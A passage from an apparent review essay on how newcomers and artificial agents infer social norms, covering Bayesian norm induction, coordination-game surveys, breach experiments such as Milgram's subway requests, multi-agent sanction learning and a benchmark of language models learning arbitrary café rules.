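| Norms change what people want, and both norms and desires affect what they do | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires both affect what people do, but norms do not change desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect what people do only by changing what they want | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Only desires matter | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Only norms matter | 0.384 | 0.461 |

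Tan and Ong favour the top model, and the participants' direct estimates support it. Participants thought that a norm would make people want to return their trays more, and would also make them more likely to do so regardless of what they wanted. The correlations are less decisive. In the tray story, two simpler models did better than the top one, and a model with no norms did equally well. Tan and Ong suggest that people may differ in how they think norms work, which would make averaged results less clear. The model with only norms did badly in both stories, so participants evidently took desires into account.

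Participants raised their estimates of both the norm and the desire when they considered somebody complying. However, many were already sure that the norms existed, so compliance could raise their estimates of the norm only slightly. The experiment was therefore better at detecting what people learn from a breach than from obedience. Tan and Ong recommend repeating it in a setting so unfamiliar that participants have no idea what the norms might be.

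### Apples, a river and 68 possible rules

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, placed a learning program in a simulated world where agents eat apples. The apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, so somebody has to clean it. Parts of the land belong to particular agents, whose appearance marks them as cleaners, farmers or "egalitarians". Three experienced agents follow five norms, such as not taking apples from other agents' land. A cleaner also has to clean the river when more than 30 per cent of it is dirty, and a farmer has to pay the cleaner in apples.

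Nobody sanctions anyone in this world. The learner instead relies on knowing what apples are worth and how the world works, so it can calculate what an agent would do with and without a given rule. It assumes that everyone else already knows the norms. For each of 68 candidate rules, it estimates the chance of an action as

$\pi(a \mid h, s, \nu) \propto \exp\!\left(Q^{\nu}(s,a)\right)$.

Here $a$ is the action, $h$ is what has happened so far, $s$ is the current state and $\nu$ is the candidate rule. $Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the value of the action, including its later consequences, to an agent that cares about obeying the rule. The exponential makes higher-value actions more likely, but not certain.

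In a simplified case, an agent stands next to an apple on somebody else's land. Eating the apple is worth 1 and walking on is worth 0. Without a norm, the agent walks on with a probability of about 0.27. If a norm reduces the value of eating the apple by 1, the two options are equally good and the probability rises to 0.5. Each time the learner sees an agent leave such an apple alone, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of about 1.86. The learner starts by giving each possible norm a probability of 5 per cent and accepts it at 95 per cent, so it would have to see ten apples left uneaten.

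Over 13 runs, the learner picked up most of the five norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps agents need to learn norms by trial and error. But the learner also accepted many rules that nobody was following. The table shows its results after 300 steps for different numbers of real norms.

| Norms in force | Share of accepted rules that were real (precision) | Share of real norms accepted (recall) |
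|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

With five norms in force, these averages suggest that the learner found about four of them and roughly nine false ones. Precision fell as the learner watched for longer, from 0.47 after 75 steps to 0.32 by the end.

Some of the false rules overlap with real ones. An agent that cleans the river whenever it is 30 per cent dirty also complies with a rule to clean it at 40 per cent. The learner updates its belief in each rule separately to save computation, so it becomes more confident in both, even though one of them already explains the behaviour.

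Other false rules came from situations that the agents avoided for different reasons. The cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so the learner concluded that agents must not move when it was more than 55 per cent dirty. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The learner made the opposite mistake about the farmer's duty to pay, where it doubted a norm that did exist. Its average confidence in that norm reached only 0.4, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner around the map to hand over the apples and often failed.

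Oldenburg and Tan also ran the learner among agents that followed no norms. They report precision and recall of zero, but because there were no real norms to find, those figures do not show how many false ones the learner accepted. Another of their experiments suggests that false rules could become a serious problem. They put together three learners with little belief in any rule. Each learner tried out rules at random, favouring those it believed in more strongly, and the others took its behaviour as evidence. The group came to agree on a set of rules, many of them useless, such as not moving while facing east.

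Oldenburg and Tan present this as a way for norms to emerge without enforcement, which is fair, since the agents did come to share beliefs about what was required. But each agent had assumed that the others already knew the norms, when the others were only guessing. A newcomer that made the same mistake could help create the norms it reports, as with the café's window seats.

Norms that spread by observation alone can also disappear when their followers die. In another experiment, six agents lived for a limited time and left successors who had to learn the norms from scratch. Prohibitions passed to the next generation even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations did not reliably do so even when they lived for 600. This was partly because only one or two agents held each role, so the others had few examples to learn from. Every ten steps, agents also reconsidered which norms to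 follow and sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through, so their successors rarely saw anyone finish it.

### What people would have done anyway

In the apple world, the programmers told the learner what agents want. Outside a simulation, an observer has to find this out. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, looked for norms in records of international politics, where nobody can list each government's plans. They estimated what would happen without a norm by training a statistical model on the recorded sequences of events.

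Training a model on records of how states behave replaces guesswork with data, but the records already include the effects of any norms that governments follow. If states nearly always warn each other before military exercises because a norm requires it, the model will expect the warning. Obedience then looks like what they would have done anyway, which weakens the evidence for the norm. An observer would do better with records from before the norm existed, or from states to which it does not apply.

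*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) takes an approach similar to Oldenburg and Tan's. Its agents look for behaviour that does not seem to benefit the agent performing it, and combine observations of many agents. They also adjust their belief in a norm based on how well the norm appears to work. This adjustment could help a hospital choose good norms, but it is a doubtful way to discover existing ones, because people hold one another to many rules that work badly.

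Behaviour that seems to go against a person's own interests can also make sense within a relationship. A man who gives his sister the last slice of cake may be following a rule about guests, or he may want her to enjoy it. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends inverse planning, the method of inferring goals and beliefs from actions, to pairs of people who act together, and its model can also infer what kind of relationship they have. The paper does not study norms, but the model could help an observer avoid treating every kindness between relatives as compliance with a norm.

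*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) still describes older methods in its review of norm identification, including Oren and Meneguzzi's plan recognition and the Bayesian model of 2016. Machine learning researchers have also worked on a similar problem, called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, where the aim is to infer a constraint from the behaviour of experts who obey it.

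Language models seem to find this kind of learning difficult. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested seven of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as newcomers in simulated places such as a café and a clothes shop. Each community had one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as a ban on a particular door or an odd way of queueing, so that a model could not rely on customs it already knew. The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the norm from the behaviour of five to nine other agents and from public sanctions. It then had to complete tasks in which the shortest path always broke the norm. The best model finished without breaking the norm in 55.3 per cent of the tests.

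Li and colleagues found that the models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but learned little from seeing other agents comply or even be sanctioned. Training did little to improve this. The finding about compliance needs some caution because the test limited what the models could remember. At each step, a model could see the previous ten steps, a permanent record of violations, and its current belief about the norm. A detour that another agent had taken 50 steps earlier could inform the model only if it had already used the detour to update that belief. Evidence from obedience builds up slowly, as the ten walkers show, so a model that loses access to each detour after ten steps is unlikely to notice that everybody avoids the same square.

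## Tests an agent can run for itself

An agent that has seen ten people avoid the same square can walk through it and see what happens, while an observer who only watches has to wait for a case that settles the question, which may never come. A newcomer to the café may not know whether the waiter objects to missing tips or to orders of coffee alone. She can test this by ordering only coffee and leaving a tip. If she does this several times and nobody shouts, she has good reason to drop the coffee rule and keep the tipping one.

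She can also question people, change what they believe or stand to gain, break the suspected rule herself, or scold someone else for breaking it. Each test rules out different rival explanations of what she has seen, and every test can go wrong.

### Asking about habits and expectations separately

The Otago agents asked a neighbour whether a candidate was a norm. People are harder to question, because a regular who hears "Do customers here sit by the window?" will say yes whether sitting there is expected or just common. Bicchieri therefore asks about behaviour, personal belief and expectations separately. *Determinants of hand hygiene compliance among nurses in US hospitals* adapts her questions to hand-washing. It covers what a nurse thinks is proper, what she expects other nurses to do, and what she believes they expect of her.

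*Unlocking the Role of Social Norms*, on women's use of public toilets in India, explains how to interpret the answers. If a woman would act the same way whatever others did or approved of, her behaviour is independent. If her behaviour depends only on what she believes others do, she is following a descriptive norm. If it also depends on what she believes they approve of, a social norm is influencing her.

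A café customer might tell the newcomer that nearly everyone sits by the window, that she likes the light there, and that nobody cares where she sits. She might also say that only about half the customers tip but most think one should. These answers count against habit and shared taste as explanations of tipping, and another hundred visits might not provide that evidence.

However, the customer may be wrong about her neighbours, as the Princeton students were about drinking. People also describe themselves flatteringly, so it helps to compare their answers with what they do. *A norm about harvest division* combined surveys in the village of Dizhengdang with interviews about real farming partnerships. Villagers also played an ultimatum game, presented as the division of a harvest, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. The paper concluded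 that villagers kept to the norm because they wanted to follow tradition, not because anyone policed it, so a newcomer who waited to hear a scolding could have missed it.

### Paying people to match one another's ratings

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found a way to reward people for reporting a shared standard instead of their own opinion. Respondents read about someone choosing between several actions, and rate each action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. The researchers then pick an action at random and pay everyone whose rating matches the most common one in the session. A respondent who sees nothing wrong with keeping a lost wallet, but knows that others do, will earn more by reporting the others' view. The scale has no neutral rating because respondents might all have chosen it just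 to match each other.

Krupka and Weber tried this on the dictator game, in which one player decides alone how to divide money with another. In one version, the dictator starts with 10 dollars and the other player with nothing. In the other, both start with 5 dollars, and the dictator can give or take up to 5. The possible outcomes are the same, but in the second version a selfish dictator has to take money from the other player. 107 people rated the first version and 92 rated the second. An average rating of −1 means everybody called the action very inappropriate, and 1 means everybody called it very appropriate.

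| Final amounts for the dictator and the other player | Giving version | Taking version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| 8 and 2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0 and 10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Respondents thought it mildly appropriate to give the other player 4 dollars and mildly inappropriate to take 1 dollar from them, although both actions left that player with 4 dollars. An observer who recorded only how much each player ended up with would have missed this difference.

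To connect the ratings to behaviour, Krupka and Weber assume that people care about both money and appropriateness:

$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a)$.

Here $\pi(a)$ is the money that action $a$ brings, $V$ is what that money is worth to the person, $N(a)$ is the average rating, and $\gamma$ is how much the person cares about acting appropriately. Suppose a dictator values each dollar at 1 and has a $\gamma$ of 2.9. In the giving version, keeping everything is worth 10 − 2.9 × 0.80, or 7.68, and an equal split is worth 7.52, so she keeps everything. In the taking version, the same outcomes are worth 7.39 and 7.70, so she splits the money equally. Krupka and Weber report that one group's ratings predicted how other people's choices changed between versions of the game. They estimate that people would give up about 5 dollars to act appropriately.

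The game can also distinguish the standards of two societies. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked 155 students at an American business school to rate possible tips on a 10-dollar lunch. The students first tried to match the ratings of others at the university and of others born in the same country, in varying order, and then gave their own views. The 46 students born abroad personally favoured an average tip of 15.6 per cent, but guessed that the university favoured 16.6 per cent. Students from countries where tips are lower than in the United States chose tips about three percentage points lower when matching people from home than when matching the university. A newcomer who wants to know what "people here" think should therefore specify which people she means.

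The results also show a weakness of the method. For the students from lower-tipping countries, the usual tip at home averages about 3.5 per cent, according to the travel guides the researchers used, and it is zero in China and Singapore. Yet when these students tried to match people from home, they chose tips of about 13 or 14 per cent. They may have grown used to American tips, but the measure also identifies the most appropriate tip, and a generous tip may be very appropriate where nobody requires one. The rating for leaving nothing is more useful to the newcomer. For tips below 10 per cent, the groups differed as expected: students born abroad rated them less harshly when matching people from home than American-born students did.

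A bystander's rating may be as useful as a participant's. *Identifying social norms using coordination games: spectators vs. stakeholders* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that ratings of the dictator game did not depend on whether the respondent was a dictator, a recipient or a third party. But the coordination game used to collect the ratings pays people to report what others will say, so it can't detect a shared mistake. In the town with the dress rule that nobody endorses, everyone would earn money by calling a breach very inappropriate. Asking people for their own views as well would reveal the mistake. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* objects that calling such experiments measurements of social norms is an overstatement, since they relate beliefs about norms to behaviour in a laboratory. The objection is fair, and the ratings also don't show whether anybody would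 enforce the standard outside the laboratory.

### Changing what people expect

If people follow a norm only under the conditions Bicchieri describes, changing their beliefs about what others do and approve of should change their behaviour. If it doesn't, they are probably acting out of habit, taste or private conviction.

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) tried this with the dictator game in *Do the right thing*. *Dictator Game Giving* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2014) describes the design. Some dictators read that most others had given at least 40 per cent of the money, or that most had given 20 per cent or less. Some read what most dictators thought one should give, and others read two conflicting messages. With either kind of message, more dictators split the money fairly when it favoured fairness than when it favoured selfishness. When the messages conflicted, it made no difference which one favoured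 fairness.

Bicchieri and Xiao also looked at what the dictators themselves believed. *Do the Right Thing* reports that when the dictators' expectations conflicted, beliefs about what others would do predicted their choices, and beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect once the first kind was controlled for. A norm of sharing may still have existed, since people who follow a norm conditionally may stop when they think everyone else has.

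The test can fail because a message about one belief also changes another. *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games* points out that people tend to assume common behaviour is approved of, so a dictator who reads that most people are selfish may conclude that selfishness is acceptable. Measuring both beliefs afterwards helps, but the experimenter then has to compare people who happened to form different beliefs, and they may differ in other ways too.

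Raihani and McAuliffe criticised the earlier experiment for having no neutral message. In their version, 1,200 people each divided 1 dollar online. Some read that most players gave at least 20 or 50 cents, some read that "it is suggested" they give that much, and some read one of two irrelevant facts about the ages of people on the website. The suggestion made players more likely to give at least the stated amount, while information about other players seemed to have no effect. But players may have understood the suggestion as a request from the researchers rather than as information about what other players approved of. The two irrelevant messages should have had the same effect, yet 48 per cent of players gave at least half after one and 38 per cent after the other. That much variation between control groups makes it hard to detect a modest effect of either kind of information.

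The newcomer should also consider whether people lose anything by complying. According to *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, beliefs about what others do may be enough to make people comply when everyone's interests align, but when people lose something by complying, as with tipping, they usually also need to think that others expect it of them.

### Breaking the rule

If nobody has broken a rule, the newcomer can break it herself to see how people react. Garfinkel (1967), in *Studies of the routine grounds of everyday activities*, had students disrupt ordinary life, for example by treating their families as a polite lodger would. According to Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*, the families could no longer make sense of what was going on, and things returned to normal only when the students explained. Most families were not amused, and one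 student's sister replied, "We're not rats, you know."

These exercises show that people notice the change, but people can be bewildered without disapproving. A mother whose son asks permission to open the fridge may worry that he is ill without thinking he has broken a rule. Even the sister objected to the experiment, not to her sibling's good manners.

In 1972, the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent ten students into the New York subway to ask strangers for their seats. *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?* (Luo, 2004) describes four versions of the request.

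| How the student asked | Riders who agreed |
|---|---|
| "Excuse me. May I have your seat?" | 68% |
| In a written note | About 50% |
| After the rider had overheard the student ask whether such a request would be all right | 42% |
| With the excuse that the student could not read a book standing up | 38% |

Subway riders treat seats as first come, first served, yet 68 per cent of the 41 who heard the plain request got up or moved over. An observer can't conclude from this that riders think people are free to ask for seats. Riders may have been too surprised to refuse, since fewer agreed when they had overheard the idea first. Or they may have assumed that only somebody unwell would ask without giving a reason, and the feeble excuse about the book would then have removed their best reason to get up. One student, Kathryn Krogh, felt sick as she asked, and later wondered whether the rider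 had noticed.

Much of the evidence for a norm against asking subway riders for their seats came from the discomfort of the people who asked. Milgram struggled to get the words out, and the first student to try gave up after 14 of his planned 20 requests. A newcomer can't rely on this evidence, because she would feel that discomfort only if she had already learned the rule. Jacqueline Williams, who took part, said, "As a Bronxite, I knew, you don't do this." A tourist might have asked cheerfully, and would have had to listen for reactions like that of the man who lectured one student on his manners.

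Such reactions may be rare. In littering experiments in Switzerland and New York, The Psychologist reports, nearly half of the Swiss breaches drew some response: 10 per cent led to a direct intervention, 25 per cent drew subtler disapproval, such as head-shaking, and in 13 per cent somebody tidied up. In New York, a third drew a response and 4 per cent a direct intervention. At these rates, a newcomer who littered five times would have a 59 per cent chance of seeing no direct intervention in Switzerland and an 82 per cent chance in New York. If she could recognise all the Swiss responses, her chance of seeing none there would fall to about 4 per cent. In the simulated places that Li and colleagues built, by contrast, every breach brings an immediate public sanction, so a newcomer whose action draws no sanction can conclude that it was allowed.

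### Changing the circumstances

When a behaviour brings a benefit, the newcomer can check whether people continue after the benefit ends. If a cafeteria stops refunding the deposit on trays and diners still return them, the refund was not their only reason. They may be acting out of habit, so she should look especially at new customers who never received a refund.

An agent can also test for a norm by making compliance easier. If Oldenburg and Tan's learner in the apple world could have kept the elusive cleaner in one place, it would have seen whether the farmer paid.

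Varying whether people think they are being watched gives results that are harder to interpret. If they stop when they think they are alone, they were probably acting for an audience, which counts against habit and private taste. But they may have feared a bully or wanted to show off, and neither motive requires a norm. If they continue, fear of being caught is a poor explanation, but habit, taste and an internalised norm all remain possible.

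Asking questions can help separate normative from merely normal behaviour. *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms* describes an experiment in which one player decided whether to trust another, who then chose whether to cooperate. The researchers asked the trusting players whether they felt entitled to cooperation, and asked the other players to guess how many of them did. They concluded that people comply when nobody is watching partly because they consider such expectations legitimate. Someone who cooperated purely out of habit would have no reason to care what the other player felt entitled to.

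Changing the circumstances can also affect more than the newcomer intended. On the Milan subway, passengers offered a seat to an apparently pregnant woman 38 per cent of the time, and over 67 per cent of the time when a man dressed as Batman had also got on. According to Nautilus' *Seeing a Superhero on the Subway*, the researchers could not rule out that he had made passengers think of chivalry. An ordinary-looking observer would be a better test of the effect of being watched.

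### Scolding somebody else

The newcomer could also tell off a customer who leaves no tip and see what the others do. If several join in, the waiter is probably not the only person who minds. If they ask what the customer has done wrong, she should doubt that the norm exists. If they ignore her, she has learned little, since people often keep quiet about norms they hold, and they may also think a newcomer has no business enforcing the rules.

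People who join in may only want to look respectable, as the students at the wine tasting did. A newcomer who scolds people confidently may also help create the norm she is testing for, as the four punishers did in the Otago park.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) lets language-model agents formally report one another for violating norms. The reporting agent states its reason, and the report may get the other agent banned. The researchers check whether an agent really violated a norm by giving a separate model a list of the norms and the agent's recent actions. A newcomer has no such list, so it can't check its own reports this way. The agents' instructions also say that they are all responsible for upholding the norms, so a second agent that files the same report may be following the instructions rather than a standard of its own.

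A mistaken accusation is unfair to the accused, and a ban may be hard to reverse. Asking the table "Is it all right not to tip here?" gives bystanders the same chance to respond without accusing anybody.

### What a test costs

Suppose a tip costs the newcomer 2, and the embarrassment and lost goodwill from a sanction are as bad for her as losing 20. If the café has a tipping norm, each visit without a tip has a 0.25 chance of drawing a sanction. If it has no norm, nobody sanctions her. She thinks the norm is as likely to exist as not, and she expects to visit 50 times.

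Always tipping costs her 100. She could instead leave no tip on her first five visits, then tip every time if anybody sanctioned her and never tip if nobody did. This costs nothing if there is no norm. If there is one, she can expect these costs:

- The first five visits cost 5 × 0.25 × 20, or 25, in sanctions.
- With a probability of 0.763, she receives at least one sanction in those visits, and the other 45 visits cost 90 in tips.
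- With a probability of 0.237, she receives none and never tips, and the other 45 visits cost 225 in sanctions.

Her average cost if the norm exists is therefore

$25 + 0.763 \times 90 + 0.237 \times 225 \approx 147$,

and since the norm has an even chance of existing, the test costs her about 73.5 on average.

More than a third of the 147 comes from her refusing to learn anything after the fifth visit. Suppose she instead leaves no tip until her first sanction, whenever it comes, and tips from then on. If the norm exists, she can expect four untipped visits, one sanction and 46 tips, for a total cost of 112. The average over both possibilities is 56. This version of the test is cheaper than always tipping only if she expects at least five visits.

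The table compares these policies with asking a local, assuming that asking carries a penalty of 1. The last column counts only untipped visits in a café that has the norm, averaged over both possibilities.

| Policy | Average cost to the newcomer | Average number of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Always tip | 100 | 0 |
| Skip five tips, then decide for good | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| Skip tips until the first sanction | 56 | 2 |
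| Ask somebody who is always right | 51 | 0 |
| Ask somebody who is right nine times in ten, and if the answer is no, skip tips until the first sanction | 56.6 | 0.2 |

The costs in the table exclude harm to other people. A waiter loses a tip with each breach, and other customers may have an unpleasant lunch or start to think that tipping is optional. If this harm exceeds about 3.4 per breach, skipping five tips is worse overall than always tipping. Stopping at the first sanction remains better than always tipping until the harm reaches 22 per breach. A single breach of a rule against digging up graves would do too much harm to justify the test.

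The newcomer loses about as much by asking a local as by using the best test that involves breaking a rule, even if the local is wrong one time in ten, and asking leads to a tenth as many breaches. She should normally ask first and save deliberate breaches for rules that are harmless to break and on which people give conflicting answers.

Counting only her own losses can also give her a reason to ignore a norm she knows exists. If sanctions were as rare as direct interventions in New York, following only 4 per cent of untipped visits, each untipped visit would cost her 0.8 on average, less than a tip. She would then save money by never tipping, at the waiter's expense.

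## Learning agents that acquire norms from sanctions

A missing tip costs the waiter money, so an observer might suspect a norm of tipping even if nobody shouted. If the café also shunned customers in red hats, she would have no such clue, because a red hat harms nobody. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls such a rule a "silly rule". The paper defines important rules, such as speed limits, as those that directly benefit somebody else when followed, and silly rules, such as dress codes, as those that do not, though the people who follow them may care about them deeply.

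Silly rules are a good test of an agent that has to learn norms, because the agent can't infer them from what would be good for the group and has to rely on how the members behave and react.

### Arrows that must stay warm

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take an example from ethnographers' work with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. They carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips in one season and used nine of them, shooting most of their game with a shotgun.

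A program that copied only the steps that make an arrow fly well would probably not smoke the feathers, and would break a norm. The evidence for the norm is that the others mock the one man who makes his arrows differently. His are 2.3 metres long, when the usual maximum is 1.7, and he uses bright feathers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rightly treat this mockery as better evidence than the uselessness of the practice. But it is only one case, and the man also keeps apart from the rest of the village, so people may mock his arrows partly because they already think him strange.

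An observer can also be wrong about which rules are silly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) mentions Latin American groups that add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. The cooks generally explain this only as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease.

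### Why a group might keep silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules help members find out whether their group still enforces the important ones. In their simulation, 100 agents meet in pairs. At each meeting, an outsider can break a rule at the expense of one agent, the victim, while the other looks on. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is one that punishes. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when it doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but it still learns whether the bystander punishes.

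Punishers pay a small cost at every meeting to signal what they are. Any agent can leave for good and earn nothing from then on, so leaving that cost aside, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members punish. Each agent estimates the share of punishers as

$p = \dfrac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$,

where $\alpha$ goes up by one whenever it meets a punisher, and $\beta$ whenever it meets a non-punisher.

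In a settled group, $\alpha$ starts at 30 and $\beta$ at 20, so the agents correctly estimate that 60 per cent of members punish. One meeting with a non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 59 per cent. In a group whose members have lost confidence, the starting values are 1.2 and 0.8, which also give an estimate of 60 per cent, but one such meeting lowers it to 40 per cent, and the agent may leave a group worth staying in. Silly rules give the agent extra meetings to correct such an error without losing anything as a victim.

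When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly and nine in ten meetings involved silly rules, about 75 per cent of the shaken groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When only 40 per cent of members actually punished, agents were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. In settled groups, where members had little left to learn, silly rules only lowered payoffs.

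The agents in this simulation know every rule from the start, so the simulation may explain why societies have silly rules, but not how a newcomer would find them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still suggest that a newcomer should expect silly rules to vary more from place to place than important ones, and should give up the silly ones first if it can't follow every rule. The second suggestion is risky because a newcomer might mistake an important rule, such as adding ash to maize, for a silly one.

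### A harmless berry made taboo

Köster and colleagues studied silly rules among agents that had to learn how to punish and when to comply. The agents used reinforcement learning, trying out actions and coming to favour those that brought more reward. Eight agents at a time foraged for berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. A hundred steps after eating a berry of the one poisonous colour, an agent began to receive only 1 point per berry. By then it had usually eaten so many other berries that it was hard to learn which colour had caused the drop.

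Each agent could also fire a beam that cost it 20 points and its target 35. The researchers compared three kinds of population:

- In the first, no berry was taboo.
- In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of everybody else, and whoever then hit it with the beam received 35 points, for a profit of 15.
- In the third, a harmless berry was taboo as well, with the same consequences.

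With these payoffs, an agent gains from firing the beam only if the target has the mark at least four times in seven, so agents had to learn to recognise the mark and to aim. Once the chance of being punished for eating the harmless taboo berry rises above about 11 per cent, the expected loss from punishment is greater than the 4 points the berry gives.

Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Populations with taboos did, but only after their members had become good at punishing. Early in training, populations with two taboos ate more forbidden berries and punished more than populations with one. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries, even though they had twice as many kinds to avoid, and they were better at avoiding poison throughout training. Some populations with one taboo also relapsed into punishing unmarked agents, but none with two did.

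Köster and colleagues think the silly taboo gave the agents more practice at punishing, because spotting, approaching and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it has eaten. However, each justified punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points, and each mistaken one lowered it by 55. The extra taboo increased the total score only in the middle of training, and the increase was clearly significant in just two of the ten periods the researchers compared. The increase tended to be larger with more players, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison worked, but it did not rise steadily with any of these.

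The published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), likewise concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general. Neither version tests whether agents can work out what a group disapproves of. The game's rules specified which berries were taboo, marked offenders with a colour and rewarded agents that punished them. An agent could learn that punishing agents of that colour earned points without connecting the colour to any berry. It would have no such marker to rely on when observing customers who leave a café without tipping.

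### Learning what the others punish

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues, came closer to the newcomer's problem. In its games, the only forbidden behaviour is whatever the agents happen to punish. When one agent comes within range of another, it can zap the other with a beam or leave it alone. Every agent receives a record of each such opportunity, including what the agent with the beam saw and whether it fired.

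From these records, each agent trains a classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability $\Psi(c)$ that a member of the group would zap in situation $c$. Training minimises

$L = -\dfrac{1}{M}\sum \left[\,z \log \Psi(c) + (1 - z)\log\left(1 - \Psi(c)\right)\right]$,

where the sum runs over $M$ opportunities, and $z$ is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it did not. The loss $L$ is small when the classifier gave a high probability to the zaps that happened and a low one to those that did not.

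The agent also receives a bonus for zapping when its classifier's probability is 0.5 or higher, and a penalty for zapping when it is lower. This bonus and penalty make the agent punish what the group punishes. The agent learns to comply in order to avoid being zapped. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards removes it from the game for a while and deducts 10 points.

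In one of the two games, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it fills, so all the agents gain if they plant the same colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. All of them would rather eat than plant. In the other game, agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. An agent's colour shows what work it did last, or that it has been eating instead.

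In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than groups without it. The groups with the classifier used zaps to punish about as often as the others in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped and when.

The agents did not always learn a good norm. The classifier amplified whatever pattern of zapping arose by chance early on, and some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. Leibo and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this study, note that sanctioning can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good.

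Agents in these games also zap each other for selfish reasons, such as to drive a rival away from a berry. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the early classifiers may have learned something as simple as zapping whoever might compete for a visible berry. The classifier cannot tell such a zap from disapproval, so it may mistake self-interest for a norm. Because each agent gets a bonus for joining in, one agent's selfish habit could become a rule the whole group enforces.

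Silence causes a different problem, because the classifier treats every opportunity to punish that an agent lets pass as approval. It recommends punishment only when the probability is at least 0.5. In the café, the waiter shouted at 10 of the 40 customers who left no tip. A well-trained classifier would put the probability of a shout at 0.25, count leaving no tip as approved, and penalise the agent for objecting to it. The agent would do better to compare that figure with the rate for customers who tipped, which was zero.

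In the cleaning game, the researchers also changed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than those with the full public record. Making the bonus and the penalty equal lowered the group's earnings slightly. In the main experiments, the researchers froze the classifier after 50 million steps. Letting it keep learning had the largest effect, with the group's earnings rising sharply and then falling.

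Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why. Agents may have gone on punishing cooperators by accident, and the classifier may have learned to recommend punishing them. Or, once everybody had stopped doing the forbidden thing, the classifier may have received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as forbidden. For much the same reason, the Otago agents forgot a norm that everybody obeyed. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but it also prevents agents from learning any later change in the norm.

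### Language models in an unfamiliar café

Agents of this generation needed many millions of steps to acquire a norm, and they invented that norm together. A newcomer has to quickly learn a norm that already exists. NormGym, a test in which Li and colleagues put language models into simulated places for 200 steps, is much closer to the newcomer's situation.

Its 50 norms are all silly rules, and they come in four families:

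| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door. |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns. |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag. |
| Allocation | 11 | Agents in orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right. |

The newcomer has its own errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It earns 10 points for each of two goals and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for a collision and 20 for breaking the norm, so one breach cancels everything it can earn from an errand. When any agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears on that agent for one step. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are always some breaches to see. At every step, the model records its estimate of the norm and its confidence in that estimate.

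After 200 steps in the café, the model can no longer revise its written belief. It then runs three errands in the same café, with new starting points and goals, and three in a place it has not seen, such as a bank or a library. The table shows how often it completed an errand without breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Same café | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
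| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four smaller models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm in its instructions | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 0% | 0% |

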